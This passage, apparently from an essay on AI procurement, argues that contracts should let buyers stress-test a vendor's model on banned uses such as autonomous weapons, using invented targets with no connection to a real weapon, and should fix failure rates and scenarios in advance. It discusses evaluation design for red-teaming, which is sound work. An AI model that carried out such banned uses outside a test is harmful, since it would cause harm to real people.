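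The contract has to permit the test. A vendor's usage policy that bans autonomous weapons might also ban simulating one, so the buyer should negotiate a separate right to test banned uses with invented targets and no connection to a real weapon. Both sides should also agree in advance on the failure rate and the scenarios. Otherwise the buyer could set an easy test to get the answer it wants, and the vendor could reject any result it dislikes.
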